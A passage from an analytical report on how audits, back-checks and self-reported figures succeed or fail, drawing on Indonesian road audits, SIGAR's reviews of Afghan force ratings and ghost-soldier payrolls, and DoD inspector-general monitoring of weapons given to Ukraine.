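There is limited evidence about the individual parts. Auditors' pollution readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they were not randomly assigned, and something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check, though Duflo and colleagues treated this evidence as tentative.

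The reforms probably depended on each other. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and reported no more accurately, and if plants had still chosen their own auditors, they could have looked for the most lenient firm despite the back-checks. An organisation that copied only the cheapest part of the Gujarat system should therefore not expect the same results.

The results also cover only two years, and over a longer period the staff who made the back-checks might have started to collude with the auditors. Pollution is easier to measure than many kinds of performance because engineers can test the same chimney by the same method. Advisers who assess a battalion's leadership may honestly disagree.

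### Audited roads in Indonesia

Olken studied the effect of making an audit certain. His experiment covered 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 each. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit by the central government. Before construction began, officials in 283 randomly selected villages learned that auditors would definitely inspect their project and read the results aloud at a public meeting.

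Olken measured corruption independently of the auditors. He sent his own engineers to dig ten small holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. He used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money.

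Some material is always lost without any theft, for example when sand blows off a truck. To estimate this loss, Olken's team built four short test roads, recorded exactly what went into them and then measured them the same way as the villages' roads.

Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7 per cent in villages with the usual 4 per cent risk of an audit and 19.2 per cent in those that expected one, a reduction of nearly a third. If the audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. One of Olken's alternative calculations put the reduction on the roads at only about 5 percentage points, but all of them gave about 9 points when he included related work such as drains and retaining walls. The estimated effect of the audits is more reliable than the estimate of theft in any one village, because an error in the allowance for honest losses would affect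 both groups.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections. Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. Officials nearly always hid the theft by overstating quantities rather than prices. Quantities are harder to check, because measuring the gravel in a road requires digging it up, while anyone can ask a supplier the price.

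Even in the audited villages, almost a fifth of the money was missing. Although inspection was certain, village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages, but they mostly reported broken procedures, such as incomplete receipts or improper tendering, which did not prove theft. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, presumably because a bad report read out in public could lose him votes.

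The officials also adapted by giving more project jobs to their relatives in villages that were audited, which the auditors did not check for. Some relatives may have been good workers, but Olken thought that officials might have been replacing one kind of corruption with another. A commander who can no longer pad his payroll might start selling fuel, so an auditor should not judge a payroll reform by the payroll alone.

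Each audit cost about $335 and reduced the missing money by about $468 per village. Olken suggested that an audit probability of 25 or 50 per cent might achieve most of the benefit more cheaply, but he did not test this.

He also asked the villagers to monitor the projects themselves. Sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money reduced missing wages, but not missing materials, which were a much larger expense. Workers had a personal reason to complain about missing wages, while any one villager would gain little from exposing a thin layer of gravel. Anonymous comment forms reduced the missing money only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, the comments were more favourable.

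An official audit may also discourage other people from checking. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined Olken's experiment and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. People may leave the checking to auditors if they expect them to do it, which is a good reason not to announce a superficial audit.

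### When money follows the figures

Governments and aid donors often pay according to reported results. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official statistics from several African countries with independent household surveys and found that the official figures systematically showed more progress.

In one of their cases, governments misled foreign donors. An aid programme paid countries according to the vaccination rates they reported, including coverage with DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Center for Global Development, a research institute that published an earlier version of the paper, says this policy led to a 5 per cent overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries. But official figures have also far exceeded survey estimates for other vaccines, so the payments are probably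 only one cause of the exaggeration.

In the other case, the governments themselves received misleading figures. When primary schools stopped charging fees and began to receive a government grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates. A school paid for each pupil has the same motive to list extra names as a captain paid for each soldier on his muster roll. Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting* reports that official figures overstated enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries examined. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of 15 or more overstatements would be about 4%.

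A donor that pays for a foreign army may receive figures that have been distorted twice. Local commanders can mislead their own ministry, and the ministry can then exaggerate the figures further before passing them on. Auditing the ministry's arithmetic would catch only the ministry's exaggeration, so the donor also needs a way to count soldiers in their units.

Household surveys were useful here because the families had no share in the payments, but surveys have errors of their own. Collins (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared 11 ways of measuring vaccine acceptance and uptake across 14 low- and middle-income countries. Estimates of acceptance for the same country and period could differ by 20 percentage points or more, depending partly on who asked the questions and how they chose the respondents. The share of people who said they had received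 a vaccine was typically much higher than official records implied. In this case the survey figures were probably the inflated ones, perhaps because some people gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted.

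## Mentors' ratings of Afghan forces, 2005 to 2021

The United States paid for the Afghan army and police for almost 20 years. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) puts the cost at nearly $90 billion. The United States wanted these forces to be able to fight the Taliban without foreign help, so it needed to know how close each unit was to that goal. From 2005 it relied mainly on ratings by the foreign officers who advised the units, as it had in Vietnam.

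Most of the public evidence about these ratings comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). Congress created SIGAR in 2008, outside the Defense Department, to audit American spending in Afghanistan. SIGAR did not train Afghan units, so it had less stake in good ratings than the advisers did, although its job was to find faults.

### How a unit got its rating

The first system, the Capability Milestone (CM) rating, ran from CM1 for the most capable units to CM4 for the least. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), the first independent audit of the system, describes how it worked.

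Foreign officers rated each Afghan army battalion and police district every month. Some were mentors, who advised a unit, and others were partners, who also operated in the same area as the Afghans and often lived, planned and fought alongside them. Partners could watch a battalion in action, but national rules limited where some NATO mentors could go.

Police mentors filled in a checklist. Counts of people, training and equipment made up 70 per cent of its measures, and the rest came from 156 questions that the mentor answered with "yes", "no" or "not observed". The form then generated a rating, which a commander could raise or lower. Army mentors had no common form for most of this period and sent in written reports, spreadsheets or slides. Counts made up about half of the factors in their ratings.

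Regional commands collected the results and passed them to the joint command in Kabul, which ran the NATO-led coalition's daily operations from late 2009. An office there combined them into a briefing, and the Defense Department reported summaries to the president and Congress. The joint command kept copies of the police forms but not of the army assessments, so it could not check most of the army ratings it passed on.

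| Ratings on 29 March 2010 | CM1 | CM2 | CM3 | CM4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army units | 34 | 53 | 48 | 15 | 150 |
| Police units | 15 | 38 | 52 | 25 | 130 |

Officials said publicly that a CM1 unit should be capable of "independent operations", but mentors' instructions differed on what this meant. An order of 30 November 2009 allowed a CM1 battalion foreign help with air support, medical evacuation and artillery. The checklist in use that day required more than 85 per cent of capability in areas such as training and equipment. A form from western Afghanistan in January 2010 required independent operations and did not mention foreign help. Two mentors could therefore follow their instructions and still give the same battalion different ratings.

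### How long a top rating lasted

SIGAR's auditors worked from October 2009 to May 2010. They visited 18 army and police units in Kabul, the north and the east, and interviewed mentors and Afghan officials there. They also read 200 police checklists from two different months, 96 reports by civilian police advisers and the few army assessments they could obtain. They did not publish a second rating of the same units (a back-check), so readers cannot tell from the audit how often mentors were wrong.

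The auditors counted how many of the units rated at least twice between February 2009 and January 2010 had fallen by at least one rating level.

| Units | Number | Fell at least one level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All army units | 137 | 52 | 38% |
| All police districts | 101 | 67 | 66% |
| Army units that had reached CM1 | 51 | 20 | 39% |
| Police districts that had reached CM1 | 31 | 22 | 71% |

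A fall in a unit's rating does not prove that the earlier rating was wrong. A police district might deserve CM1 in March and lose half its trained men by August. Mentors said that such losses were common because police deserted or their superiors moved them to provincial headquarters, and that nobody systematically trained the replacements.

Careless rating can also produce falls. Suppose a battalion deserves CM1 all year, but its mentors wrongly mark it down in 4 per cent of their monthly ratings. Over the 11 months after the first rating, the chance of at least one mistaken fall is 1 − 0.96¹¹, or about 36 per cent. This is close to the army's 39 per cent, so modest rating errors alone could explain it. Eleven of the 20 battalions had regained CM1 by January 2010, which fits either rating errors or brief setbacks. Only 4 of the 22 police districts had done so, so their decline was probably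 mostly real.

Under either explanation, a CM1 rating was a poor basis for deciding where mentors could leave, because that decision depended on whether the unit would still be capable several months later.

### A battalion with 469 men

In March 2010, the 1st battalion of the 3rd Brigade, 205th Corps, had 796 posts and 795 men assigned to them. It therefore got CM1 for personnel, one of six categories in an army unit's rating. But only 469 of those men, or 59 per cent, were present for duty. If the rating had used the number of men present, the battalion would have got CM3.

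Some of the 326 missing men were probably on approved leave and others had gone absent without permission, so they were not necessarily ghost soldiers. The measure was reliable but not valid, and it could produce the top rating without anyone lying, since the posts and the names could both be correct.

The battalion was an extreme case of a general problem. The joint command itself reported that 74 per cent of assigned soldiers in combat units were present, yet 99 of 150 army units had the top personnel rating. Police ratings used the number of men "available", which included men on duty elsewhere.

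Equipment counts could mislead in the same way. Bati Kot, a top-rated police district in the east, had ten vehicles when the auditors visited but only three capable drivers. A mentor in Kunduz told the auditors that if a district's numbers were good, the form "will spit out a high CM rating" even when he was trying to report much lower competence.

High ratings did not always depend on high counts, however. Six of 35 top-rated army units had less than half of their authorised equipment, so army mentors were evidently willing to overlook shortages. The auditors also heard of poorly supplied units that fought well. SIGAR recommended that mentors rely more on their own judgement and explain it in writing. This would probably have made the ratings more valid but perhaps less reliable, as advisers' opinions of local government had been in Vietnam.

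### Missing reports and Baghlan-e Jadid

Many police ratings were out of date. The table shows how many assessments failed to arrive each month.

| Month | Assessments due | Missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 63 | 12 | 19% |
| October 2009 | 108 | 33 | 31% |
| November 2009 | 108 | 23 | 21% |
| December 2009 | 72 | 32 | 44% |
| January 2010 | 89 | 7 | 8% |
| February 2010 | 126 | 23 | 18% |

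Over the six months, 130 of 566 assessments (23 per cent) were missing. The summaries repeated old ratings in their place, in some cases for four months, without marking them as old. Assessments were missing when a mentor team had left, when a new team was taking over or when the team could not travel safely. The gaps were therefore probably not random, and the most dangerous districts may well have gone unassessed most often.

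Some of the reports that did arrive were based on little evidence. One team in Kabul had so much other work that it sometimes telephoned its police districts instead of visiting them, but it continued to submit ratings. Staff at the joint command thought the police data changed suspiciously little from month to month, but they had too few people to investigate.

Baghlan-e Jadid, a police district in northern Afghanistan, reached CM1 in August 2008 and, according to the joint command, held that rating for nine months. In June 2009 it became the only district to graduate from its training programme. Graduation meant that the district could function on its own, so the coalition withdrew all its mentors and stopped assessing it.

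The joint command's summary for March 2010 still rated the district CM1. SIGAR had asked to visit in February, but American police mentors in the region refused because the district was not secure. An official at the joint command said the district was "overrun with insurgents" and that in his opinion the police force had "withered away to the point that it barely functions". An American officer in the region added that most of the police had no uniforms and most had not had basic training.

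This is strong evidence that nobody should have been reporting a CM1 rating in 2010, but weaker evidence about the 2008 rating. No outsider inspected the district in either year, and the police might have been competent until the mentors left. The officer's remark about training, if accurate, suggests that either the original rating was too high or most of the trained men had left. Two other districts had come close to graduation and then declined after their first mentors withdrew.

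The Defense Department's reports to Congress also contained an error that made the police look worse than the evidence showed. They gave ratings for as many as 559 police units, although mentors or partners were assessing only 229 in March 2010. The department listed unassessed units as CM4, the lowest level. It said its figures came from the coalition's training command, which had included units that had received equipment or training but no assessment. A district rated CM3 at its first real assessment would then appear to have improved from CM4.

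### The cost of a good rating

Units had a reason to avoid the top rating, CM1. Mentors brought protection, supplies, money and prestige, and the coalition reduced their number when an army battalion reached CM1. Police districts could eventually lose all their mentors. A mentor in the north pointed out that the police's own supply system hardly functioned, so they depended on foreigners for repairs and most supplies and had no reason to want them gone.

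Mentors and joint command officials told SIGAR that this discouraged units from improving. The coalition teams that checked army battalions before they could receive CM1 reported the same fear, that the rating would mean "you're on your own". These are foreigners' accounts of the Afghans' motives, and the audit does not identify a unit that underperformed on purpose. But the incentive was real, and it could harm the units as well as distort the ratings, because a commander who wanted to look dependent might leave his men untrained.

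Forms based on counts raised ratings, and the fear of losing mentors lowered them. These effects did not necessarily cancel out, because the first applied to any unit with full rolls and stores, while the second probably mattered most to units just below CM1. The ratings could therefore be too high for a well-supplied but badly led battalion and too low for a good one that wanted to keep its mentors.

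The checks before an army battalion's promotion to CM1 were the system's best protection against inflated ratings. The police had no such checks, which may be one reason their top ratings did not last as well. But police posts were also small, scattered and exposed to attack, so the comparison cannot show how much the checks helped. By February 2010 the coalition had moved four of the seven teams that did the checks to other work.

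The joint command accepted most of the criticism, calling SIGAR's work accurate, well-informed and comprehensive. It agreed at least partly with all ten recommendations addressed to it in the final report. SIGAR had dropped two other recommendations after the command objected and described what it was already doing. The command had ordered a replacement for the CM system in late April 2010, two months before SIGAR published the report.

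The training command agreed with the three recommendations addressed to it but complained that the audit was out of date. SIGAR replied that its auditors had visited units in February and March and used records up to 29 March. It added that the internal review the command had offered as newer evidence did not cover the ratings. The command also said it had doubted the CM system since autumn 2009, and cited a Defense Department report dated October 2009. According to SIGAR, the department did not issue that report until April 2010, a few weeks after the auditors briefed the commanders on their first findings.

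### The replacement tool

The Commander's Unit Assessment Tool (CUAT) ran from April 2010 to July 2013. It corrected one fault by recording the number of soldiers present for duty as well as the number assigned. But SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) reports that the Afghan units supplied these numbers themselves, along with the figures for equipment and training. Advisers used the numbers to help them judge the unit overall and in 14 areas such as leadership and logistics, so their ratings could depend partly on self-reported data. SIGAR found that weak literacy and numeracy in the Afghan forces made those data less reliable.

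The joint command published encouraging results. The table shows totals from SIGAR's figures for the first and last quarterly rounds it examined. The top rating in both rounds was "independent with advisers".

| | January–April 2012 | April–July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Army units on the list | 204 | 316 |
| Army units assessed | 200 | 195 |
| Top-rated army units | 20 | 93 |
| Top-rated share of those assessed | 10% | 48% |
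| Police units on the list | 366 | 517 |
| Police units assessed | 342 | 116 |
| Top-rated police units | 65 | 64 |
| Top-rated share of those assessed | 19% | 55% |

SIGAR reasonably took the army figures as a sign of some improvement, since advisers assessed almost as many units in 2013 as in 2012 and gave the top rating to more than four times as many. But advisers did not assess 121 units in 2013, so the share of the whole army that deserved the top rating could have been anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of those units deserved it, to 68 per cent, if all of them did.

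The police figures show how leaving units out of assessments can make a force appear to improve. The share of assessed units with the top rating almost tripled, although the number of such units fell by one. Nearly all of the change occurred because weaker-rated units were no longer assessed, so any later improvement in those units would not have been recorded.

The names of the levels also changed four times in 16 months. In April 2010 the highest level was "effective with advisers". By July it was "independent", and in August 2011 it became "independent with advisers". The lowest rating for an assessed unit changed from "ineffective" to "established" in October 2010. The joint command told SIGAR that it made these changes because ratings had become inflated and advisers did not understand the differences between levels.

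SIGAR found in its 2014 audit that the standards behind the overall levels stayed mostly the same under the new names, but said in its 2023 evaluation that these changes made it impossible to track progress over the long term. The later claim seems too strong for the overall ratings, but it fits some of the individual areas better. For example, an army unit needed more than 85 per cent of its critical equipment for the second-highest equipment rating in September 2010, but only 75 per cent from August 2011. A unit with 80 per cent could have gained a level without receiving any more equipment, although other thresholds became stricter.

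The way headquarters reviewed the forms was a subtler problem. New adviser teams tended to rate a unit lower than their predecessors had. Officials said this was because the new teams did not have access to earlier observations, but the old teams might also have become too optimistic or wanted to leave with a success. Some regional commanders began to review assessments to prevent reductions that advisers had not properly justified. The joint command reviewed every rating that changed, up or down, but lacked the staff to review unchanged ones.

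An adviser could therefore avoid questions by repeating last quarter's rating. Where a regional commander challenged only reductions, the checks would also tend to keep ratings too high. Checking a random sample of unchanged ratings would have been an easy way to find out whether they were accurate.

Lieutenant General Mark Milley, replying to the audit on behalf of the American command in Afghanistan, objected that SIGAR had concentrated on a tool that was no longer in use. SIGAR answered that it had received no official notice of the tool's replacement until late August 2013, after its fieldwork. Milley also objected that commanders combined the ratings with battlefield reports and other information. This point is fair, since a flawed rating does less harm when commanders have better evidence.

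Milley also rejected SIGAR's recommendation to give advisers clearer guidance. He cited a September 2013 order that required each comment to answer three set questions, and said the joint command checked every comment. SIGAR withdrew the recommendation. Checking comments can show whether an adviser has explained a rating, but someone still has to visit the unit to find out whether the explanation is true.

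### Fewer observers and secret ratings

In July 2013 the joint command replaced CUAT with a monthly report on brigades and larger formations. Advisers assessed the same units each time, which made trends easier to follow, but they no longer rated individual battalions. Foreign troops were leaving, and officials admitted that they would be less confident in their assessment of the Afghan forces as a whole.

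They planned to rely more on the Afghans' own readiness reports, which the joint command itself described as complicated, out of date and poor at measuring effectiveness. The Afghan army created 168 posts for literate officers to assess their own units. The joint command meant to compare the Afghan reports with its advisers' ratings three times between August 2013 and August 2014. The comparison was a sensible test while advisers still saw the units for themselves, but it would become less useful as they took more of their information from the Afghans.

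SIGAR's *Reconstructing the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2017) records that in 2014 the joint command decided to classify future assessments. Secrecy helps an army hide its weak units from the enemy, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing mistakes. Readers of the older public reports could see, for example, that the Defense Department had given the number of army units rated in May 2009 as 83 in one report and 50 in another.

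A fourth system began in January 2015 and rated only headquarters. Its highest level, "sustainable", required a headquarters to have been "fully capable" for three months in a row, which at least tested whether good performance lasted. The American military warned that the system did not evaluate the entire force. A corps headquarters could have a competent staff while the battalions under it were hungry and badly led.

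### Ghost soldiers and the biometric payroll

Those funding the police payroll had suspected that it contained false names long before these changes. In August and September 2007 an American task force surveyed 81 per cent of Afghan districts and compared the police it found with the interior ministry's payroll. It could verify 76 per cent of 45,731 names, which left about 11,000 unverified.

Not all of those 11,000 were ghosts. When American officers visited Kama district in 2006, 28 of the 60 police on the roster worked there, but some of the others were working in the provincial capital. Still, SIGAR's best estimate is that about $300 million a year went on pay for police whose existence nobody could verify.

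The American training command tried four automated payroll systems. The last, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, had cost $64.8 million by June 2021. Planners wanted it to exchange data with a separate database of biometric records, which identify people by physical features. If each name on the payroll needs its own biometric records, a commander cannot add an invented soldier without finding a real person to enrol.

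According to SIGAR, the two systems never exchanged data automatically. The Defense Department said that staff compared them by hand every month, but SIGAR still found 7,100 duplicate national identification numbers in the payroll system. Staff also stopped counting police and soldiers in person during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even a perfect link could not have stopped commanders from reporting men as present after they deserted or died, because enrolment shows only that a man once existed and joined.

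Large discrepancies could also have innocent causes. In April and May 2019 the payroll system listed fewer than 80,000 soldiers as eligible for basic pay, while the defence ministry's records showed about 181,000. The Defense Department said changes to the list of authorised posts might explain the gap, because a soldier without a post at the end of the pay period was not eligible. The difference of more than 100,000 is therefore a poor estimate of the number of ghost soldiers, although it shows that neither figure was a dependable count of the army.

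The police figures for the last weeks of the war are harder to defend.

| Date in 2021 | Police on the payroll system | Reported present for duty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 111,850 | 96.5% |
| 29 July | 112,431 | 94.2% |
| 14 August | 112,924 | 93.5% |

By 29 July the Taliban had captured about half of the country's districts, and on 15 August the government fell. Yet the number of police reported present had dropped by only about 2,400 since June, from roughly 107,900 to 105,600, and the number on the payroll had risen. Some police may have retreated and reported for duty elsewhere, but it is very unlikely that nearly all of them did.

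Defense Department officials credited the system with giving them their first sign of rising desertions after Ramadan ended in May. It may therefore have shown the direction of the change while greatly understating its size. SIGAR found that the department had ignored obvious signs that the defence ministry was overstating its numbers, and questioned $232 million in salary payments. Some of that money had gone to suspicious units, some had never reached soldiers' accounts, and some payments lacked documents, so the total is not an estimate of pay for ghost soldiers alone.

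In July 2021 President Biden spoke of nearly 300,000 serving members of the Afghan forces. Khalid Payenda, a former Afghan finance minister, later estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 had been available. He knew the government's finances from the inside, but his figure was not a count, and he may have wanted to blame the security ministries for the defeat. Even if the true number was well above his estimate, it could still have been far below the official one.

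Iraq had a similar scandal. In late 2014, a few months after Iraqi units collapsed at Mosul, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi announced that investigators had found 50,000 ghost soldiers on the army's payroll. He had only recently taken office, so he could expose the fraud without taking the blame for it.

### What the collapse says about the ratings

The Afghan forces were supposed to defend the country alone, and in August 2021 they failed almost as soon as they had to. That failure is not a conclusive test of the 16 years of ratings, because a force can collapse for reasons that no rating of its units would have captured.

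SIGAR considers the American decision to withdraw the most important of these reasons. The 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban convinced many Afghan soldiers that their ally was abandoning them. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 but far fewer after the agreement. In May 2021 the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left. Some units ran short of food, water and ammunition because the government could no longer fly in enough supplies. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists, while the Taliban persuaded one district after another to surrender.

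Surrenders of this kind can spread through good units as well as bad ones, because a soldier who expects the next district to surrender has little reason to die defending his own. An accurate rating of his battalion in 2019 could not have predicted whether he would expect neighbouring districts to surrender two years later.

From 2011, the highest CUAT level was "independent with advisers", a phrase SIGAR rightly calls self-contradictory. A unit with this rating could not necessarily fight without advisers. Its collapse after they left therefore does not prove the rating false, but it does show that the rating measured something different from the stated goal, a force that could sustain itself.

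A fairer test would compare how long higher-rated and lower-rated units held out. Outsiders cannot easily do this, because the later ratings were secret and covered only headquarters. They would also have to allow for where each unit was and how hard the Taliban attacked it. The payroll figures failed more clearly, because a count of the men present should have fallen when soldiers went home, whatever they felt about the withdrawal.

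SIGAR says that the military came to use the rating systems to create "the illusion of progress over time". This is a fair description of the systems' effect, given the changed names and the unmarked old ratings. These are weaker evidence of intent, since officers had often recognised the faults themselves and some of the errors made the forces look worse. The Defense Department said that the 2023 evaluation had important insights but disputed some of its conclusions. It had earlier declined to review an interim draft and refused SIGAR access to its staff, so SIGAR had to rely heavily on former officials, some of whom had reputations to protect.

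Afghan forces had faced smaller tests before 2021. When the United States reduced air support in early 2015, the Taliban launched well-coordinated attacks. The Afghan forces recovered the lost territory only with American help, according to Carter Malkasian, a historian of the war whom SIGAR cites. This was direct evidence of how much they depended on support that mentors took for granted in their ratings.

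In 2009, the coalition could have obtained such evidence from Baghlan-e Jadid while losing only one district. The police there were the only ones it had deliberately left to work without mentors, but it stopped assessing them the day the mentors left.

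## Checking weapons supplied to Ukraine since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine billions of dollars' worth of weapons but kept its own staff away from the front. It came to depend on reports from Ukrainian forces, as it had on reports from Afghan forces after most of the mentors left Afghanistan. Checking weapons is simpler in one respect, because an inspector only has to find an item and read its serial number, while mentors had to judge whether a unit could fight.

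### The normal checks

The US Department of Defense (DoD) applies strict rules, called enhanced end-use monitoring, to certain weapons it supplies to other countries. These weapons contain sensitive technology, are especially easy to divert to unauthorised users, or could do serious harm if diverted. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) lists the types Ukraine had received by June 2023: night-vision devices, Switchblade attack drones, AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, and Javelin anti-tank and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles with their reusable launchers. Rifles and ordinary artillery shells are not on the list, so audits of this programme cover only a small part of the aid.

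In peacetime, staff from the Office of Defense Cooperation at the US embassy in Kyiv check the serial number of every tracked item within 90 days of its arrival, and then once a year. They also inspect the sites where Ukraine stores the weapons. The results go into a database run by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, part of the DoD. If a deadline passes without a recorded check, the database lists the item as overdue.

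The system had gaps even before the invasion. In 2020 the inspector general found that American officials generally followed the rules for Javelins, but did not fully follow them for night-vision devices until 2018, four years after the first deliveries. Ukrainian forces did not always report lost devices promptly, and some serial-number stickers fell off in combat.

### When inspectors could not reach the front

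The US military command for Europe suspended the inspections on 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion. An American official resumed a few checks in safer parts of Ukraine around May. In July the Kyiv office moved more staff to supply hubs in Poland to check weapons before they crossed the border. In March 2023 it still had only one American employee and three local staff there.

Ukrainian forces therefore did much of the checking themselves. At first they wrote serial numbers on paper receipts, and from autumn 2022 they also used handheld barcode scanners. They kept their ten scanners at supply depots, not at the front. A scanner prevents copying errors, but Ukrainian soldiers still decided which items to scan, so the data the Americans received was self-reported.

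In December 2022, the DoD formally allowed such self-reporting where its own staff could not work safely. Under an agreement with the Kyiv office, Ukrainian forces were to report on night-vision devices twice a year and on all other tracked items every quarter. They were to report any loss within four days.

### What the first wartime audits found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's first wartime review, published in October 2022, found that the Kyiv office had been unable to monitor the weapons as the rules required. It made no recommendations because the DoD was already looking for other methods. The inspector general's January 2024 evaluation covered the period up to June 2023, and a follow-up in December 2024 covered the next year. The table combines their figures.

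| Date | Value of tracked items | Share of items overdue | Value of overdue items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2023 | – | 87% | – |
| 2 June 2023 | $1.699 billion | 60% | $1.005 billion |
| 12 July 2023 | – | 56% | – |
| 31 May 2024 | $2.61 billion | 12% | $200 million |

The DoD blacked out the number of items in the public reports. *US Improperly Tracks Nearly $2 Billion in Weapons for Ukraine* (Burrow, 2024) cites the New York Times for a total of nearly 40,000 in the first evaluation. Burrow also says 69 per cent of the value was overdue, but the inspector general's figures give 59 per cent.

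To find out who was doing the checks, the auditors sampled 174 items added to the database between October 2022 and February 2023.

| Who checked the item | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American staff, before delivery to Ukraine | 47 | 27% |
| American staff, in Ukraine | 15 | 9% |
| Ukrainian forces, in Ukraine | 73 | 42% |
| Nobody | 39 | 22% |

Ukrainian forces had made more than half of the recorded checks. The American checks in Poland were independent of Ukraine, but they could confirm only that a weapon was about to be delivered. DoD staff had observed fewer than one in ten items after delivery.

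A second sample, of 129 launchers delivered before October 2022, had much worse results. These launchers can be reused after firing. Nobody had checked any of the 68 Stinger launchers, and American staff had checked only 8 of the 61 Javelin launchers, leaving 94 per cent of the sample unchecked. But according to a footnote, the auditors drew the sample from launchers that had no recorded check or were last checked before October 2022. It apparently excluded older launchers that had been checked since then, so 94 per cent is probably too high for all the early deliveries.

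The overdue figures also contained American errors. Agency staff overlooked a March 2022 e-mail listing Stinger launchers and did not enter the serial numbers until May 2023. In February 2023 the database lacked more than half of the Stinger launchers the United States had sent, and the missing ones could not be listed as overdue. In the sample of 174 items, 73 had the wrong date for their next check, often because the database had allowed 90 days instead of a year. Such mistakes can make the overdue share too high. Another 14 scanner checks had never reached the main database.

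### Overdue, lost and diverted

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the DoD "can't account for" more than $1 billion worth of weapons. These weapons were overdue for inventory, which means only that the database had no check recorded by the deadline, not that they were missing. A weapon listed as overdue may be in a depot, with a unit at the front, or destroyed.

A Javelin missile that Ukrainian soldiers fired in its first week would become overdue 90 days later and remain so until Ukraine reported the missile's serial number. For the first year of the war, Ukraine reported only how many missiles it had fired, so the database continued to list thousands of used missiles as active.

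A lost item is one its owner no longer has. The DoD counts theft, misplacement and destruction as losses, so a loss report does not rule out crime. A diverted item has gone to someone the United States did not authorise to have it. A stolen missile could be overdue, lost and diverted at once, but most overdue items may be neither lost nor diverted.

Ukrainian forces were slow to report losses. Between October 2022 and mid-February 2023, they submitted five reports covering 44 lost or destroyed night-vision devices, on average about 246 days after the loss. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) covered reported losses of $62.2 million up to November 2023, less than 4 per cent of the value of the tracked weapons delivered by June 2023. True losses were probably higher because reports came late.

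The inspector general found that many of these reports were late or incomplete, partly because the rules gave inconsistent deadlines and sometimes too little time to investigate. American staff did not consistently review the reports they received. The inspector general recommended that the staff look for signs that the enemy had captured a weapon or that someone had misused it, and that Ukraine's reports include this information.

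### Why the overdue share fell

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes the fall in the share of overdue items from 60 to 12 per cent partly to better American procedures and partly to Ukraine's quarterly reports. The improvement was large, but the exact share is slightly uncertain. The evaluation also states that the number of items rose by 63.8 per cent and the number overdue fell by 73.2 per cent, which would leave about 10 per cent overdue rather than 12.

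The Kyiv office also removed items from the overdue list when Ukraine reported them as fired, lost or destroyed, so the drop in the number overdue does not mean that inspectors found most of these weapons. If 60 missiles are overdue and Ukraine reports that its soldiers fired 40 of them, the number overdue falls to 20 without anyone seeing a missile. About half of the items that Ukraine listed as used, lost or destroyed in its report for the first quarter of 2024 were already gone before November 2023, but the Americans had not had the information to remove them from the list.

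Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had arrived in 2022, and 91 per cent of those had no recorded check at all. The inspector general and the Kyiv office thought that many had been fired, destroyed or lost before Ukraine kept proper records by serial number. This is the most likely explanation for the missiles, but it is an inference, because a missile sold in 2022 would also have no recorded check.

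The Ukrainian reports also mistakenly listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, which Ukrainian forces later reported as still on hand. False write-offs are a serious weakness in any such system because a dishonest storekeeper could report a missile as fired and then sell it. In these cases, however, deliberate concealment is unlikely because Ukraine revealed the errors itself. The quarterly reports also included serial numbers missing from the American database, so the self-reported data helped to correct the official record.

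### Weapons from other countries

Allied governments also gave Ukraine American-made weapons from their own stocks. They needed permission from the US State Department, which did not always tell the DoD. The inspector general sampled 175 of these items and found no recorded check for 52 of them (30 per cent). Only 54 had a recorded check when Ukraine received them, including one of the 50 Stinger missiles in the sample. By contrast, in a separate sample of 141 items sent by the United States itself, staff had entered 137 in the database within 45 days.

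GAO, the congressional auditor, also found in August 2024 that DoD officials often did not know about these transfers until the weapons reached Ukraine, "if at all" (quoted in Defense One, 2024).

Some of the apparently missing weapons may never have left the country that promised them. The database listed a group of Stinger missiles and launchers that the State Department had approved for transfer, but 99 per cent had no recorded check. An American official in the donor country believed that the country had never sent them.

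### The dispute over self-reporting

The DoD argued that without Ukrainian reports it would often have no information. Colonel Garrett Trott, who headed the Kyiv office, wrote in November 2023 that Ukraine had more than 50,000 tracked items, mostly with units beyond the area where his staff could travel. His staff was too small to inspect them all even without travel limits. He also warned that an accurate, up-to-date database of stocks could reveal military secrets.

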